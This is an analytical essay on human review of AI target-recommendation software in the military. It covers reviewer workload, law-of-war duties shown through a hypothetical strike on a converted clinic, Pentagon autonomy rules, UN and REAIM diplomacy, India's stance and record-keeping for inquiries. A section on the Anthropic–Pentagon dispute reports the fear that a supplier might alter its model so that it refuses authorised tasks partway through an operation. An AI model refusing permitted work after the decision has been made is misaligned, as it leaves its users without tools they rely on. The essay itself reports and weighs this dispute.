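Whether people have enough time to review the software's suggestions depends largely on staffing. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, claims that 3,000 targeting options a day make meaningful review nearly impractical and reduce the person in the approval chain to a formality. At ten minutes each, 3,000 reviews take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. A large command could find 63 analysts if it considered the checks important. A command with only ten could properly review 480 options a day, and would have to limit the software's list to that number. Without such a limit, reviews can become as short as the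 20 seconds alleged in Gaza.

Extra time achieves little without independent information. Suppose 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations come from outdated records, and the reviewer's screen draws on the same records. Even a careful reviewer can't catch more than 4 of the 10 from that screen. To catch the rest, he needs a source that isn't copied from those records, such as a recent image, a report from another service or somebody to telephone. On the *Vincennes*, Rogers had the authority to hold fire, but he depended on what his team told him. The investigation faulted an officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed to Rogers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

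Authority to refuse is the hardest of these to verify from outside. Shinghal says that commanders must be able to override a recommendation and to abort or delay a strike. He also says they are under pressure, because a commander who hesitates may lose the target and one who acts on bad advice has no "moral buffer". If an army questions officers who overrule the software but not those who follow it, most will learn to follow it, even if the regulations allow them to refuse.

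Records can partly show whether reviewers rely on the software too much or too little. If a headquarters has approved 5,000 recommendations without refusing one, either the software is extraordinarily accurate or the reviewers don't feel able to refuse. Planting errors among the recommendations would show which. A high refusal rate proves little by itself, because the reviewers may be rejecting correct recommendations.

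In such cases, the cause is the organisation rather than the reviewer's psychology. Kahn and colleagues note in the cadet study that if an organisation's procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. CSET's brief gives a civilian example from Britain, where the Post Office's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The software involved no AI, and many people could have questioned its figures, but the Post Office treated them as more reliable than the evidence that they were wrong.

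*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, and that officials should certify designs before awarding a contract. The argument holds in some cases, such as when the software does not store the source of each report, because training cannot help a reviewer see information that is not there.

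But Patriot and Aegis suggest that armed forces can still make many choices afterwards. CSET's brief describes them as very similar systems with the same range of manual and automatic modes. The Army made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft and taught them that the equipment could be wrong. Both approaches led to disasters, so neither is a model to copy. An armed force that finds its reviewers approving everything can still change the default setting, the number of reviewers and the length of the list without waiting for new software.

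## Law, rules and responsibility for decisions

A commander who approves a strike remains legally responsible for it even if software proposed the target. The ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* explains that the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to all means and methods of warfare, including AI. The ICRC counts decision-support systems among the military uses of AI. It is harder to settle what the commander and the people who produced the recommendation should have known.

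### The duties before an attack

Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. A military objective is something that contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and whose destruction would bring a definite advantage. A clinic or school is civilian unless the enemy is using it for military purposes.

Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a lawful target is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula settles this, because lives and military advantage have no common unit. Software can estimate how many people are near a target, but the estimate may miss people farther away who would also be harmed. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) points out that civilian infrastructure in cities forms a complex,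 interconnected system. A program that counts the people around an electricity substation could leave out the hospital patients who depend on its power.

Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. If doubt remains about whether the enemy is using a school or a house, attackers must presume it is civilian.

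These rules appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that India never joined and the United States never ratified. The main duties still bind both countries as customary law, although states have disagreed about details such as the presumption in cases of doubt. Lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, not what an inquiry discovers later.

### A warehouse that became a clinic

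Suppose a database lists a harbour warehouse as a store for missile parts. An analyst last checked the entry six years ago, and the port authority has since turned the building into a clinic for sailors. Software ranks the warehouse 12th on a list of 40 fixed targets for a strike in four days, partly because it stands near a naval pier. The screen shows the date of the last check in small type. The commander approves the target after two minutes, and a missile hits the clinic.

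The entry also lists the building as empty at night, so the software estimates that no civilians will die. One outdated record has therefore undermined the checks on both distinction and proportionality.

The commander could not have known about the clinic, but he could see the entry's age. If 2% of such buildings changed use each year, about 11% of six-year-old entries would be wrong, or four or five of the 40 if all were that old. Checking each entry against recent images might take an hour, so five analysts could check the list in one working day. The commander had four days, so the check was feasible, and approving the target without it probably breached the duty to take precautions. The conclusion could be different for a mobile launcher about to fire.

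A breach of that duty is not necessarily a war crime. The crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. This commander honestly believed he was attacking a weapons store, but military law can still punish negligence. The state is also responsible for breaches by its armed forces, whether or not a court convicts anyone.

The staff should have known how often analysts refreshed the database and whether another office held newer information. The legal adviser should have asked where the estimate of zero deaths came from. If it came from the same entry as the target's description, the two checks were not independent.

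A tester could not have known about this building but should have known how the software treats old records. A test that included old records would have shown whether the software ranked targets lower when their records were old and whether users noticed the dates. If testers reported the weakness and a senior officer deployed the software anyway, much of the responsibility belongs to that officer.

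The supplier should have known whether the ranking took age into account and told the buyer. American law gives suppliers a reason to disclose such problems. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not.

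Outdated data also reportedly led to the strike on the school at Minab. Whether anyone broke the law there depends on what the commanders saw and how much time they had, and the Pentagon has not published either. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is correct, since software cannot stand trial, but an inquiry that looked only at the person who clicked "approve" would miss the faults of the staff, the tester and the supplier.

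### Rules written for weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, contains several requirements that could have helped in the harbour case. Its last published text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires realistic testing, legal review, trained operators, data sources that relevant staff can audit, and monitoring after fielding. However, the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems".

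Whether the directive applies can therefore depend on where a program runs. Its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that use autonomy to point out potential targets to an operator or to prioritise selected targets. The directive therefore applies when a missile battery's own computer ranks targets. It probably does not apply to a program at headquarters that sends the battery the same ranking, unless officials count the program as part of the weapon.

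Even if the directive covered the harbour software, it would not require the strictest check, which is approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding. Most autonomous weapons need that approval, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so would be software that leaves the choice of each target to a person. The directive is mainly meant to prevent "unintended engagements", in which forces hit something that nobody meant to target. In the harbour case, the commander meant to hit the building but was mistaken about what it was. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that was an unintended engagement.

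In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no updated text appears to be public.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A program that only advises is hardly a weapon, but if it changes how a force chooses thousands of targets, a lawyer could reasonably call it a means or method of warfare. Article 36 does not bind India or the United States as treaty law, although the American directive requires legal reviews of the weapons it covers.

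Whether a system is classified as a weapon affects how much review it faces. Under a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026, lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

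### Arguments over extending the rules

The case for extending the rules to advisory software is that who dies often depends more on the choice of target than on the missile's guidance. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller change. It says it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action fall under the directive, and calls for the update to settle this. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and his question covered software that recommends targets.

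The distinction between software that advises and software that acts may also be eroding. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the text and reported, in an article carried by NDTV (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*), that it envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output and holds commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war. If monitoring replaces approval, software first used to advise commanders could become part of an autonomous weapon even if the military buys no new weapon.

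The main argument against extending weapons reviews to decision-support tools is that almost everything in a headquarters influences an attack, including weather forecasts and fuel calculators. If every such tool needed a review, staff might go back to spreadsheets that nobody reviews. Reviews would also delay updates. If the software changed monthly and each review took 10 days, every version would wait about a third of a month for approval. Officers might also treat a certificate as a reason to check less, as the West Point cadets did when they heard that an adviser was extensively tested.

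Some rules already apply to advisory software. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require it to be traceable and reliable, cover AI generally and not only weapons. But a command in a hurry can easily neglect these principles if no review is required.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these drawbacks. It could cover only software that proposes or ranks people or objects for attack, or that estimates civilian harm. It would then apply to the harbour software but not to a fuel calculator. Reviewers could approve a range of changes in advance, so that only larger updates needed a new review.

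NOTUS reports that the US Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Because the provision covers planning, it would apply directly to decision-support platforms. But the bill does not define the appropriate level, so a two-minute approval might satisfy it.

### What the Red Cross committee and the United Nations have proposed

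The ICRC (2026) repeats its call for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, with clear prohibitions and restrictions. For decision support, it has instead made 16 preliminary recommendations on responsible development and use, according to the event page for its *AI in Military Decision Making*. It made them in an April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, which it intended to help states comply with existing law.

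The difference is reasonable, since a ban on decision support would remove tools that could protect civilians, such as one that finds a school on a target list. But a state can ignore a recommendation without breaking any rule, and militaries already use decision support on a large scale.

The submission responded to resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly's first on military AI, adopted in December 2024. The Assembly adopted a second in 2025. On 1 December 2025 it also adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, with broad support, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026). These resolutions show what governments are willing to endorse, but are not binding.

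States also met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges on military AI. In its briefing for the meeting, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch listed weighing expected civilian harm, which is the core of proportionality, among the decisions into which militaries are bringing AI.

### REAIM and the fall in support

Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome document contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. States would share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

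More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's document in 2023 and more than 60 endorsed the second's in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore institute. At the A Coruña summit, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, though the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. Neither the United States nor China, the two countries whose choices matter most, endorsed it. The principles could still be useful to a smaller state that wants a checklist for its own purchases.

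### India's votes and reasons

India is not on the A Coruña list, although Pakistan is. India does not appear to have publicly explained why, and its record at the UN suggests that the reason is not a general opposition to rules.

In 2024 India abstained on a General Assembly resolution about autonomous weapons. India (2024) argued that the right forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which a group of government experts already discusses such weapons. A year later it voted for the next resolution. India (2025) acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to accommodate its concerns but still preferred the CCW, where it sees a chance to balance military necessity with humanitarian needs. Because the CCW group works by consensus, India can block a text there, but other states can outvote it in the General Assembly.

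India voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI but abstained on two paragraphs. In its explanation, India (2025) accepted that humanitarian law governs armed conflict but rejected any obligations under human rights law, including for military AI. This could affect investigations after a strike, because human rights law generally requires an effective investigation when state forces kill someone, whereas humanitarian law focuses the duty to investigate on suspected war crimes. An honest mistake at the harbour might therefore lead to a fuller inquiry under human rights law.

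At the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva, which India co-sponsored, Indian ambassador Charanjeet Singh said that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. India takes a similar view of nuclear weapons. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds that both resolution 80/23 and India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament put human judgement at the core of nuclear decisions.

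India's position is consistent but leaves practical questions open. Almost all governments agree that humans remain responsible for decisions, but they have said much less about how long a review should take, what the reviewer should see, or who may inspect the records.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also limit how armed forces use software, through contract terms or by building models to refuse certain tasks. In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two later disagreed over its terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

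Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power autonomous weapons, though he said such weapons might prove critical to national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, or any similar model, in such weapons. This part of the dispute was therefore mainly about possible future use.

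In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled one designation unlawful, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

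The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. The judges accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but said the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Lin had found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

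After the September ruling, the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling did not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon has a good point that a commander cannot plan an operation around a tool that might stop working partway through. It can also argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to fight. Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do. A refusal the supplier has announced in advance is also easier to plan for than a confident wrong answer.

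A contract could meet much of the Pentagon's concern without giving it unlimited use of the software. It could forbid the supplier to change a fielded version without consent, list the excluded uses, and require the software to record each refusal. NSPM-11 leaves less room for such a compromise. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, according to the introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

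Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented the harbour strike, because a person approved the target. The company distinguished between autonomous weapons and advisory software in almost the same way as Directive 3000.09.

### The records an inquiry would need

The Pentagon's traceability principle calls for auditable data sources, methods and design documents. Those would show how developers built the harbour software, but an inquiry would also need a record of what happened on the day.

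| Record | What to keep | What it would show in the harbour case |
|---|---|---|
| Data seen | A copy of each item the software used and each item on the screen, with its source and date | Whether the commander's screen showed the entry's age |
| Model version | The exact model, settings and thresholds, and any instructions to a language model | Whether a recent update had changed how age affected the ranking |
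| Output | The full ranking, scores, warnings and explanations | Why the warehouse came 12th |
| Human action | Who opened, changed, approved or refused each item, when, and for what reason | Whether anyone looked at a recent image in the two minutes before approval |

Investigators need copies of the data, not just links to it. If an analyst corrects the warehouse entry the morning after the strike and the database overwrites the old one, nobody can prove what the commander saw. The Indian Army's 2022 request includes a rule to keep only updated reports, which could cause this problem.

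With complete records, investigators can rerun the decision and change one thing at a time. They could correct the warehouse entry and rerun the same version of the software. If the building drops off the list, the outdated entry explains the recommendation. If it stays, the ranking method is also at fault. They could run the previous version on the original data to see whether an update had contributed to the error. With a language model, investigators would have to repeat each run many times and compare the range of answers with the one in the log. They also need the supplier to keep old versions, because a company that runs its model on its own servers may otherwise retire them.

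Storage is a weak reason not to keep such records. If each recommendation took 20 megabytes, including images, 1,000 a day would add up to about 7.3 terabytes a year, which fits on one large disk. Secrecy is a stronger objection, since a complete log would reveal sources, methods and targets to anyone who stole it. Armed forces could encrypt the log and let only cleared investigators read it.

Logs can also be misleading. A record that a commander had an image open for ten minutes does not prove that he studied it, and officers who expect an inquiry may type the same safe reason for every decision. The software would still have to create the log, because people involved in a fatal mistake may remember it wrongly or have reasons to leave things out. For the same reason, an office outside the unit should hold a copy that the unit cannot alter.
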